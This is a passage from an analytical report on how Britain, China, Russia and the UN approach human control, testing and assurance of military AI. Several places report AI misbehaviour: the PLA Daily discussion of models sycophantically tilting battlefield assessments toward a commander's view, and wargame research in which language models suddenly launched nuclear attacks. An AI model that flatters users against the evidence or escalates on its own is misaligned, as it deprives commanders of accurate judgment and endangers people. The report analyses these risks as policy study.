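British policy requires "meaningful human control", exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American requirement for "judgment", this does not require a person to approve every action, although "control" sounds stricter. An article in The Cove describes the British requirement as "appropriate human oversight", which is weaker, since a person can oversee a machine without being able to change what it does.

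For every agreed use, the team must state where this human involvement takes place and who is accountable, and must re-examine both when the use changes. Suppose engineers walk behind a mine detector and check each of its marks by hand. If the Army later mounts the same software on a vehicle that drives ahead by itself, that form of involvement is lost. An auditor can check that the team has written a new account, but will find it much harder to judge whether the involvement it describes is enough.

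In its 2025 report, the UK Ministry of Defence explained the phrase mainly in terms of the human as "the accountable actor". This emphasis is risky because an officer who has only ten seconds to assess a strike has very little control over it, even if he or she is fully accountable for it.

### The first year of the British rules

The UK Ministry of Defence reported in October 2025 that its progress was at a "formative stage". Over half of its organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority were not yet using AI. In their statements, the senior officers all identified a shortage of qualified people as the biggest problem. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* found in October 2026 that the Pentagon has a similar difficulty. The British report summarises the officers' statements but does not identify any system that failed a check, so outsiders cannot tell whether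 the process has ever stopped one.

*Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) criticises the secrecy, the reliance on contractors and the weak safeguards. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) calls for mandatory testing and more transparency as Britain prepares to spend over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. The directive already requires testing, with some exceptions, so the call for mandatory testing makes most sense as a demand for tests that no team can skip, with results that people outside the ministry can see.

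### An assurance case for a mine detector

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is good enough for a particular use. It states a claim, the evidence and why the evidence supports the claim. Civilian safety regulators use much the same form. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), on American defence AI, organises all the evidence on a system, from the origin of its training data to its cybersecurity tests, around such claims. The British directive also recommends evidence to support the argument that testing was sufficient.

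Suppose army engineers want an AI that reads signals from ground-penetrating radar on a small uncrewed vehicle and marks buried anti-tank mines. The main claim is that they can rely on it to clear tracks in dry, sandy soil. A short case might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The AI finds at least 99% of the mines | A separate team buried 299 mines, and the AI found them all | An AI below 99% would achieve this less than one time in 20 |
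| The trial resembled the real task | Soil surveys and intelligence on the enemy's mines | The trial used the same soil and types of mine |
| Crews respond correctly | In exercises, ordinary crews stopped at every mark and every warning of unsuitable soil | The crews did not know where the mines were |
| The AI will stay reliable | Engineers record what they dig up and repeat the trial after each update | The records or the new trial would reveal a decline |

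Even if all four supporting claims are true, they do not establish the main one. On a track with 20 mines, an AI that finds each with 99 percent probability has an 18 percent chance of missing at least one. The engineers therefore need a second check. If a metal detector found 90 percent of the mines that the AI missed, the chance of missing at least one would fall to about 2 percent. But this assumes that the mines the AI misses are no harder than others for the metal detector to find, and both might well miss a plastic mine.

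The second row is the weakest part of the case, because the enemy chooses the mines. A new model with an unfamiliar shape could make the 299 successes irrelevant, and testing on another thousand of the old mines would not help. The fourth row also has a gap, because digging at each mark reveals only false alarms. The engineers discover a missed mine only if the second check finds it or a vehicle drives over it.

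Two competent auditors could disagree about whether this case is acceptable. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which draws on discussions with people in industry and regulation, identifies the lack of objective criteria for judging such cases as a problem. It also describes a conflict with trade secrets, since a supplier may want to hide the inner part of its case. An auditor of the mine detector might then see the 299 successes but not whether the supplier had trained the AI on the same test site.

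### Can principles without a pass mark bind anyone?

A sceptic would argue that "appropriately understandable" is a test nobody can fail, so a defence ministry can approve whatever it wants and call it responsible. NATO's experience supports this view. It adopted the principles, did not publish the standard that would have made them specific, and then announced its purchase of Maven without mentioning the principles.

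Defenders reply that principles work through purchasing, because a company that wants to sell to a defence ministry will design its product around the questions it expects the ministry to ask. The UK Ministry of Defence reports that its directive has helped companies understand what the ministry wants. The law firm Burges Salmon advises suppliers to treat the Defence AI Centre's 2026 handbook as an indication of the evidence they will need. NATO's venture capital fund, NIF (2026), attaches the six principles to its responsible investment strategy.

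This reply is only partly convincing. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that the British duty to monitor AI at "an appropriate rate" has not yet led to concrete contract terms. Organisations within the ministry have reported a pressing need for more consistent terms. Without them, a supplier whose mine detector gets worse after six months may have no obligation to report the decline, repair the detector or hand over the data that would explain the problem.

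No single pass mark could sensibly cover both a mine detector and a program that drafts job advertisements, so it is better to set a figure in the contract for each system. Principles can have real effects if they make officials write that figure down. The British rules come closer to this than NATO's because they require performance targets for each system and identify who must accept the remaining risk.

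### The Political Declaration and the summits

The US-led Political Declaration of November 2023 extends similar commitments beyond NATO. It calls on states to subject military AI to "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" within well-defined uses and throughout its life. If a system keeps learning or updating, states should check that its critical safety features have not degraded. Like the Pentagon's ethical principles, the declaration calls for safeguards such as a way to shut off a system that misbehaves. A year later, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain but not China or Russia.

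A separate series of summits, known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), has attracted a wider group of states but gradually lost the two most important ones:

| Summit | States endorsing the outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

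The Hague text called in general terms for responsible use. The Seoul participants were more specific and listed testing protocols and continuous monitoring among the measures to develop. The principles from A Coruña, which Britain, France and Germany endorsed, include human responsibility, risk assessment and robust testing. None of the three texts is legally binding or sets a required level of reliability. The purchasing argument is also weaker here, because a declaration affects a contract only if a government adopts it in its own rules.

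Directive 3000.09 still requires tests and shut-off mechanisms, so the American refusal in 2026 does not mean that the Pentagon has dropped these requirements. The refusal does suggest that the United States has become less willing to make such promises jointly with other countries. China's refusals are also poor evidence of what its forces require, because China has set out its own position on human control in separate papers.

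## Controllability in Chinese policy papers and army writing

China wants the military uses of AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", according to its November 2025 white paper on arms control, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs has posted in English. In American policy, "controllability" means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. The white paper's section on military AI does not define "controllable", so the word's meaning has to come from other Chinese texts.

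Chinese diplomats write for other governments, mostly at the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and their papers deal mainly with whether a person can stop a weapon. Chinese officers and defence scholars, who write for each other, pay more attention to whether AI would work in a war and whether a commander could believe what it reports.

### Five features of an "unacceptable" weapon

Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes a paper from April 2018 in which China gave five features of such weapons. China kept the list in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), where it describes the "unacceptable" weapons that states should ban:

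- *Lethality*: the weapon carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill.
- *Autonomy*: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
- *Impossibility of termination*: once the operation has started, there is no way to end it.
- *Indiscriminate killing*: the weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- *Evolution*: the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

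China considers a ban clearly justified for weapons that have all five, and suggests a treaty modelled on the existing protocol against blinding lasers. Very few weapons would qualify:

| Weapon | Lethal | No human control | Cannot be stopped | Indiscriminate | Evolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's defensive gun, with a crew watching | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Munition that hunts one type of radar without a radio link | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it has a timer | No | No |
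| Drone swarm that improves its tactics in flight but obeys a recall signal | Yes | Arguably | No | No | Possibly |
| Simple anti-personnel mine | Yes | Yes | Arguably | Yes | No |
| Imaginary drone that kills everyone it meets, ignores all commands and teaches itself new ways to attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The mine is the existing weapon that comes closest, but it contains no AI. China would probably call it automatic rather than autonomous, because it wants the UN experts to distinguish between the two.

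An engineer can take a weapon out of the banned category by changing a single feature. Kania points out that adding a fail-safe to shut down a malfunctioning weapon would be enough, as would giving the weapon the ability to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. The fourth feature, indiscriminate effect, also makes the proposed ban largely redundant, because the law of war already prohibits indiscriminate weapons. A drone that killed everyone it encountered would be illegal even if its operators could switch it off.

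"Evolution" is the feature closest to worries about advanced AI, but it is hard to apply. It excludes a target recogniser that did all its learning before deployment, no matter how badly it behaves. It covers a weapon that keeps learning in the field only if the result exceeds "human expectations", so a developer who expected the weapon to learn almost anything could argue that the feature does not apply. China accepts that autonomy and evolution need more specific criteria.

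*China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online post, quotes a journal study that calls China's threshold for banning an autonomous weapon "extremely high" but also reports interviews with Chinese delegates who disagreed. The delegates expected rapid progress to produce weapons without any human oversight soon, especially in countries like the United States. They may be right about that, but such a weapon would still escape the ban if it chose its targets carefully or had an off switch.

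Seven European states, including France and Germany, proposed a similar division between banned and regulated weapons. They would outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. The European ban could cover a weapon that is not indiscriminate and does not learn anything new.

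In 2018 the Chinese delegation also stressed that it wanted to ban only the *use* of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. A state can develop a weapon and promise not to use it without contradicting itself, but other states would have little reason to rely on that promise in a war if the state had already stockpiled the weapon.

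The army's definition was much broader than the diplomats'. Kania cites a 2011 military dictionary that defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The radar-hunting munition easily meets that definition. The dictionary is old and the army's thinking has probably changed, but it shows that the diplomats chose their narrow list when a broader definition was available.

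### Rules for the remaining weapons

China would let states keep and regulate "acceptable" autonomous weapons. These may be highly autonomous as long as they are always under human control, people can suspend them "at any time", and they comply with the law of war. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) asked only for "efforts" to ensure that people can suspend them at any time.

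Taken literally, the 2022 condition is stricter than the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which does not generally require that humans be able to recall a weapon. A munition that has no radio link and attacks only radars would fail the condition, but it would not be "unacceptable" either, because its targets are limited and it does not evolve. China does not explain which rules apply to weapons that fit neither description, although many of the autonomous weapons that armies want are of this kind.

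The text better fits a narrow reading, in which a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five features. China does say that its list of features is not exhaustive, which gives some support to a broader reading in which any weapon that fails the "acceptable" test is unacceptable. But the broader reading would ban any autonomous munition that its operators cannot call back, and China proposes a treaty only for weapons with all five features.

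China leaves each state to decide on "specific measures" for regulating acceptable weapons in light of its own situation. Its other requests are sensible but general. The 2021 paper calls for training operators, holding people accountable and avoiding the premature use of technologies that could have serious consequences. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a submission to the UN by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, proposes a system of testing and assessment based on levels of AI risk, but does not set out the levels or the tests. The British directive, by comparison, specifies who must approve a system at each level of risk.

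The November 2025 white paper adds that China sees a need for a "quality control system and risk response mechanism". This could become a serious testing requirement, but the section on military AI does not name anyone to run it. The section also drops the demand that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time, and gives a different reason for human control, "to prevent unauthorized actions". On this view, an uncontrolled weapon is dangerous partly because it does something nobody with authority ordered.

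The Defence Ministry uses much the same language as the diplomats. Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI* translates remarks by Wu Qian, a ministry spokesman, who wanted weapons to always remain under human control. This is at least a sign that the foreign ministry speaks with the armed forces' agreement.

It is unclear whether the five features are still China's position. In an October 2025 statement posted by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the delegation supported first seeking agreement on which weapons a binding treaty should cover, then negotiating the treaty "when the conditions are mature". China's *Working paper* (2025), dated 27 November, supports further talks and does not repeat the list. China may be keeping the list in reserve, or it may be willing to bargain over it.

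### The US-Chinese statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called it the first such statement by the two countries. Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting made the same point.

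The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. Suppose early-warning software mistakes a satellite launch for an attack and a leader has ten minutes to respond. If the leader orders a launch, a human has made the decision, so both governments have complied with the statement. The statement also provides no way to check compliance. A government could hardly prove that its launch procedure has no automatic step without revealing how the procedure works.

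A promise of this kind is still useful. Officials on both sides can cite it if a colleague proposes automating a launch, and diplomats can use it as a starting point for harder questions such as early warning. Diplomats may get a chance to raise those questions in government talks on AI. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a collection of essays from Tsinghua University, says the two countries' presidents agreed in May 2026 to hold such talks (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

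### What the army's newspaper prints

PLA Daily is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which heads the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It has published many articles about who should be in charge when commanders use AI. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of its articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for relevant keywords. In 2018, 45 articles explicitly gave a human commander the final decision on operations that use AI. In 2025, 153 articles did.

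That is a 3.4-fold increase, but articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period. The newspaper therefore makes the point only slightly more often relative to its coverage of the subject. Lim's count does show that growing enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the point.

The newspaper usually argues that AI can sort sensor data and draft options, but only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. This argument doesn't depend on AI being inaccurate, so more accurate AI would not refute it. But, like the British emphasis on an accountable human, it does not ensure that the commander has time to examine the machine's plan.

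Articles in PLA Daily have less authority than an order but more than an ordinary opinion piece. Lim explains that the paper publishes nothing without official authorisation. A message it has repeated for eight years is therefore good evidence of the army's official line, but poor evidence of what officers privately think or how units behave. A single signed article shows only that the leadership allows officers to discuss an idea.

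In one such article, of 21 January 2025, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng are unusually frank about losing control of AI. Both work at the National Defence University, which trains the army's senior commanders. Hu has held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the army's first large computer wargaming system. The article is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with human intelligence.

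Rong and Hu see a dilemma in using AGI as a deterrent. If people keep the authority to fire, the weapons lose much of their speed and so frighten an enemy less, but handing over that authority lets machines decide who lives and dies. They mention wargame research in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, and cite the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he had never seen something more intelligent controlled by something less intelligent.

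The newspaper article predicts that AGI will reduce some miscalculation, since it could make fewer mistakes than human analysts. But AGI could also make leaders overconfident, and if it favours the attacker, each side has a reason to strike first. The article concludes that AI must remain under human control and be "aligned" to human values. It gives no method for achieving either, perhaps because it is only one page long.

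### Sycophancy in command

In June 2026 PLA Daily warned of a more immediate problem, sycophancy, which is the tendency of an AI model to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false. The article called it a "severe threat" to the army, according to Liu's South China Morning Post report, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*.

The newspaper blamed the way developers train models, including the use of human feedback. In this training, people compare answers and the model learns to produce more of the kind they prefer. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so if raters reward agreement often enough, the model learns to agree even with a user who is wrong.

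If a brigade commander tells a sycophantic model that the enemy's northern flank looks weak and asks for an assessment, the model stresses the reports that support a northern attack and plays down one about tanks in the area. If another officer tells it that the north looks strong, it gives the opposite assessment. Testers can check for this by asking the same question with opposite opinions attached and counting how often the answer changes.

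This is an unusually direct alignment concern for a military newspaper. Most military rules on control deal with machines that do something their operators do not want, such as a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle. A sycophantic model appears to do what its user wants, so the user sees no reason to press the off switch. The fault arises because training rewarded the model for winning approval, while the commander needs accuracy.

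Sycophancy also undermines PLA Daily's usual reassurance that the commander has the final say. The commander still decides, but the model has tilted the evidence towards a choice the commander had already made. According to the article, this raises the risk of miscalculation, losses and collateral damage as the army brings generative AI into command, intelligence and wargaming. An army is especially vulnerable because junior officers may also hesitate to contradict a superior, so a sycophantic model removes what might have been an independent check.

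Two months before its warning about sycophancy, the newspaper had called it "inevitable" and necessary for the army to embrace AI, according to a South China Morning Post summary reposted in Loosley (2026), *China's military mouthpiece said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point"*. The warning is better read as advice on how to adopt military AI than as an argument against it.

### What Chinese experts distrust

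Two American studies have examined Chinese expert writing more systematically. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), from Georgetown University, started with 130 Chinese-language journal articles published from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. People affiliated with the army wrote 20 of these, defence industry researchers 16 and academics at civilian universities 12. The other 11 had mixed affiliations or gave none.

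Bresnick found deep doubts among Chinese authors about whether AI was trustworthy. Some feared that people could lose control of AI systems and that this could escalate a conflict. Several blamed the "black box" problem, in which the difficulty of tracing how a neural network reached its answer makes its mistakes hard to predict. One worry was the use of poorly explainable AI in nuclear early warning, a use that the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi does not mention.

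Data was another problem, because China has not fought a war in over four decades and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. Researchers at a naval academy reported that some military data existed only on paper. Even combat data might not help much, because it can be hard to establish what a sensor detected in the confusion of battle, and training a model on wrong labels teaches it to make errors.

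On testing, the experts made several complaints:

- No force can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet.
- The tests are expensive and can themselves be dangerous.
- The army lacks standards for testing AI, so developers have no common guide.
- It is hard to measure how "intelligent" a system is, and users do not trust what they cannot measure.

Some authors called for standard datasets for AI-guided missiles and dedicated test sites for uncrewed equipment. Others wanted each manufacturer to test its own part before engineers joined the parts. A drone would then undergo one test alone and another within its swarm, where a new kind of failure might appear.

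American testers would recognise most of these complaints, but outsiders can compare American criticism with a published manual. Bresnick noted that China's army had not released official guidance on its concepts for "intelligentized" warfare, the Chinese term for war in which AI plays a central part. The study also treats an author's recommendation as evidence of a weakness, because open criticism of the army could damage a career. This assumption is reasonable but can mislead, since an engineer who recommends better test sites may already have decent ones.

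These articles are now four to six years old and mostly concern older kinds of AI. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, covers January 2024 to July 2025. It reviews more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers linked to the army, along with public statements by senior officers.

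The shortage of realistic data was still a common complaint, particularly for underwater operations and air combat. Newer worries included hallucinations, in which a model invents facts, and backdoors that an enemy could use. Some scholars feared that AI would make mistakes so unlike human ones that its users would not think to look for them. For instance, a reviewer used to human analysts confusing two similar tanks may not check whether the software has mistaken a shadow for a tank.

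Chinese researchers had also begun to propose remedies. Scholars at an army research institute developed a framework for rating how vulnerable different AI systems are. Others suggested standard training courses for officers, or displays that adapt to how uncertain the user is. Wang and colleagues warn that journal articles may not reflect what the army does in practice, so units may not be using any of these proposals.

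The two studies seem to disagree about escalation. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites feared that new technology could destabilise relations between major powers, while Wang and colleagues found little attention to escalation or to AI acting outside human control. Chinese experts may have become less worried, but how the studies chose their articles could explain much of the difference. Bresnick searched for AI together with words such as "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", which would tend to find authors interested in escalation. The January 2025 article on AGI, which falls within the later study's period, does discuss both dangers.

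Procurement records are closer to practice than journal articles are. Lim describes a March 2026 article by Bresnick and two co-authors, who examined thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and found prototypes for targeting, cyber operations, undersea tracking and decision support. A request shows what the army wants to buy, but not whether the product later passed a realistic test. The public evidence of weak Chinese testing is therefore still mainly what experts wrote several years ago.

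### Party control as a reason for caution and for automation

The Chinese army serves the Communist Party, and Heath (2025) argues in *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* that it remains focused on keeping the Party in power rather than on preparing for war. This could make the army's leaders wary of autonomous weapons. A drone that attacks without orders might start a war that the Party did not choose, and an AI system that gives unpredictable answers could embarrass the Party at home. Kania recalls a Chinese chatbot that went offline after answering "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party.

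The army's style of command also suggests a preference for keeping AI under close control. RAND's *How China Thinks About Command and Control* (2025) describes that style as traditionally centralised and considers a possible change to a system in which subordinates make their own decisions within a superior's guidelines. Kania argued in 2018 that an army hesitant to give its own people such freedom would be even more hesitant to give it to machines. The white paper's concern with "unauthorized actions" fits this explanation.

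PLA Daily rarely gives this reason. In Lim's collection, arguments about battlefield command outnumber arguments about Party control by well over 20 to one. Wang and colleagues found no articles specifically about making military AI "politically reliable", though they suggest the army may assume that any AI it uses already is. Lim adds that professional and political arguments are hard to separate in the Chinese army, so the count reflects how authors phrase their arguments but not necessarily their motives.

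The leadership could also turn to automation because it distrusts its officers. The army has long complained of "five incapables", meaning officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. In January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced investigations of two of the most experienced commanders, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. By August, according to Lim, only Xi and one other member remained on the seven-seat Central Military Commission. Bresnick and two co-authors suggest that leaders may want AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

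Lim thinks the leadership may be replacing commanders with AI, against the army's stated view. PLA Daily gives almost no support to the idea. Lim's claim is plausible, but the evidence is mostly circumstantial. The army is buying decision-support software while the Party removes commanders, and the leadership might have done both for unrelated reasons.

The two motives can also coexist, because they apply to different kinds of AI. A leadership preoccupied with control could sensibly want software at headquarters that drafts orders for fifty battalions, because it gives the centre more control over its officers. The same leadership could also fear a swarm that chooses its own targets at the front, because it leaves the centre with less control.

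Software at headquarters depends on what officers report, and the purges may make those reports less reliable. An officer who has seen superiors disappear has a reason to exaggerate a unit's readiness, and plans made with the software would then include battalions that cannot fight. Lim found some 340 PLA Daily articles on AI and the quality of its data, but none that attributed bad data to fear of the purges. The Central Military Commission knows that false reporting happens, because its disciplinary rules of late 2025 warn against "fabricated training results".

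Systems that rely on sensors, such as a program that tracks submarines, are less exposed to this problem, but people still report the test results. If officers are afraid to admit that an exercise went badly, they may be just as reluctant to report that a new AI system failed its trial. Better standards would then do little to make the results trustworthy.

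## Human control left to each state: the Russian position

In 2022 Russia adopted a policy paper, called a "concept", on how its armed forces should develop and use weapons with AI. Russia's 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General gives the concept's title and year but quotes none of its text. *No New Rules Needed* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, describes the concept as internal guidelines on human accountability but doesn't quote any of its rules.

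Russia's papers for the UN are much more detailed. Their measures may well come from the concept, but Russia presents them as its national position rather than as quotations from it.

### What Russia counts as control

Russia committed itself in 2021 to human control over autonomous weapons, however advanced they become. In 2024 Russia listed eight ways to exercise it, and it has repeated the list almost unchanged since:

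- greater reliability and fault tolerance (the ability to keep working when a part fails);
- limits on the types of target;
- limits on how long, where and on what scale the weapon operates;
- timely intervention and deactivation;
- tests in a real operating environment;
- operators who have mastered the procedures;
- checks on production;
- checks on disposal.

Several of these eight are not control in the ordinary sense. Factory inspections make a weapon more likely to work as designed, but they don't help anyone stop it. Russia also does not specify how many of the eight a weapon needs, so a very reliable munition that does not respond to any command after launch might qualify as being under human control.

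The 2024 and 2025 papers contain one firmer statement, that a weapon's control system "should provide for" intervention that changes how the weapon operates, including partial or complete deactivation. This intervention can come from a human operator or an "upper-level control system", which could presumably be other software, such as a program that coordinates a swarm. The June 2026 paper omits the statement and lists intervention as only one of several possible methods. That paper covers military AI in general, so the omission may not be a change of policy.

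Russia also suggests that operators continuously monitor a weapon and be able to order an emergency stop. This would be stricter than the Pentagon's directive, but Russia presents it as an optional way for states to reduce risk.

Russia (2026) lists reliability as a means of control and as an advantage of AI, but objects to discussing "reliability, explainability and traceability" because it considers such categories subjective and "non-legal". These positions are consistent if Russia accepts reliability as a goal for its engineers but not as a standard that other states can hold it to. The 2024 and 2025 papers call for comprehensive tests at every stage and for "readiness criteria", but they do not give the criteria or say who decides whether a weapon has met them.

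Like China's list of five features, Russia's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon covers few weapons in use today. The weapon must be fully autonomous, work "without any involvement of the operator" and be something "other than ordnance". The last condition seems to exclude loitering munitions, which are among the weapons most likely to choose their own targets. Russia (2018) already wanted to separate existing, highly automated systems from "future" ones with advanced AI.

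### The case against a new rule

The Russian argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, already applies to all weapons, including those with AI.
2. States can enforce it through their own legal reviews of new weapons.
3. Each state may choose how people control its weapons.
4. The world therefore needs no new rule and no common measure of "meaningful human control".

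Hardly any government disputes the first premise, but critics doubt that the general rules are precise enough. Although the law of war prohibits attacks on civilians, it does not specify how predictable a weapon must be before a commander may launch it. States have added rules for particular weapons before, such as the ban on blinding lasers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people.

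Russia replies that states only need to apply the present law faithfully. Russia (2024) told the other parties to the convention that this law "does not need to be adapted". Russia also says that machines can reduce the harm from an operator's mistakes or mental state. But in its June 2026 paper, it calls a "unified and clear understanding" of how the law applies to military AI a "necessary precondition" for states to meet their obligations. If states lack that understanding, the existing law is not yet sufficient. Russia could answer that they can reach it through discussion, without a treaty, though they have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014.

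The second premise is weak because each state reviews its own weapons by its own method and need not publish the result. Russia regards this flexibility as an advantage because states differ in their technology and circumstances, and it accepts a voluntary exchange of good practice. Other governments still cannot tell whether a secret review was careful. A review also cannot stop a commander from later misusing a lawful weapon.

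The third premise is the most contested. Suppose one country requires an operator to confirm every target, while another relies on factory inspections and a list of permitted targets. In the Russian view, both maintain human control. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) told the UN talks that current wars provide evidence of "nominal" or "performative" control. It wanted states to define how much control they require and to consider how to verify it.

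Russia argues that "meaningful human control" is not a legal category and that the term only politicises the talks. It also asks who would decide, and by what criteria, whether a country uses military AI "responsibly", and suspects Western states of writing rules that restrict only their rivals. These concerns have some merit, since the American and British phrases leave a great deal to each ministry's judgment. But states could replace a vague standard with a more precise one, such as a maximum flight time or a fixed search area. Russia would have difficulty calling such limits unworkable, because it already lists limits on time and area as means of control.

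Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not quite follow, because a common rule could be useful without being necessary, for example by making each side's weapons more predictable to its enemies. Russia therefore adds that restrictions are premature until states agree on terms. The talks run by consensus, so Russia has a large say in when they agree.

Russia has also resisted moving or widening the discussion. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) explained a second vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons by accusing its backers of undermining the expert group. Moyes (2023) writes in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* that the group had ejected observer states, international organisations and campaigners from a session at Russia's insistence.

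The Lieber Institute places the United States alongside Russia in the "traditionalist" camp, which considers present law adequate. The two differ in practice because outsiders can read the Pentagon's directive and check whether it fills the gaps that this view leaves to each state.

### The draft text at the UN talks

From 2024 to 2026 the UN's group of governmental experts worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Russia had rejected a very similar phrase in its 2025 paper.

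| Subject | Russia's papers, 2024–2026 | Draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of human control | Each state chooses | States should take a list of common measures |
| Stopping the weapon | Intervention and deactivation | Timely deactivation, a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism, or both |
| Limits on use | Possible limits on targets, time, area and scale | States should limit these, as well as the number of engagements |
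| Testing | Tests at all stages, including realistic ones | Tests and evaluation, including realistic simulations |
| Learning during use | No specific limit | The weapon should not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention |
| Legal review | National, with voluntary exchange of practice | The same, plus a review of significant changes |

Most of the draft's measures are recommendations, worded as things that states "should" do, and many of them are measures that Russia treats as optional. The draft sets no required level of reliability. Its clause on stopping is easier for a munition beyond radio range to meet than a strict requirement for a recall signal would be, because a self-destruct timer could satisfy it. The clause on learning is a substantive addition, though the word "significantly" is open to interpretation.

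States finally agreed on a later text than the December draft. The UN disarmament office, UNODA, lists a further version from June 2026 and two drafts of the final report, the second dated 3 September. The group adopted the report by consensus the next day. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) gives the number of states as 128.

At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. The chair's account in the United Nations' automatic transcript of the meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, indicates that the final text still covers human judgment and control, risk reduction, and accountability.

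### How the main military powers responded

Russia welcomed the report at the September meeting but said its position was unchanged, and it wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. China also welcomed the report and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate for the next stage. Neither committed to a binding treaty.

In 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan and seven other states submitted draft articles with prohibitions based on existing humanitarian law (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). By November 2026, however, press reports listed the United States with Russia among the opponents of a stronger outcome. Israel's view is less clear. It did not block the September consensus, and UNODA's list of working papers for 2026 includes none from Israel, Russia, China or the United States.

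Support for a treaty was broad. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Halfway through the review conference in November, the coalition counted 98 in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In a statement on 18 November, the Red Cross urged states to act (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

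Two days later the conference extended the drafting work to 2028 without opening negotiations on a protocol. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), says that the experts will recommend whether the text should be legally binding. The outcome is close to what Russia wanted, although the group now has to "elaborate" an instrument, not just talk.

### How autonomous Russian weapons are

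Russian officials made large claims about military robots and drones before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, said in May 2021 that Russia had begun serial production of "combat robots capable of fighting on their own". In November that year, President Vladimir Putin said Russia had more than 2,000 drones, including some with AI. RAS-NSA, a Canadian research network, compared such statements with what was known about the weapons used in the invasion and found "a much different picture".

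According to an April 2026 article from the Lieber Institute, machine vision helps Russian drones navigate and recognise targets, while a human commander still makes the final decision to attack. The article does not base this on an examination of captured drones. It is decent evidence that software assists Russian operators, but it does not establish whether Russian munitions select targets alone.

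Russian military thinking points towards more autonomy. Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use* describes official statements in which AI collects and analyses data and a human makes the final decision. It also describes military writers who expect AI to take over creative functions that people have traditionally performed. Defense News' *Russian defense plan kicks off separate AI development push* (2024) reported that Russia announced a ten-year defence plan in August 2024 with a separate section on AI. Russian defence companies and military bodies have also discussed national standards for AI terminology and classification. Common terms would make a test requirement easier to write but do not themselves set one.

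### Control under jamming in Ukraine

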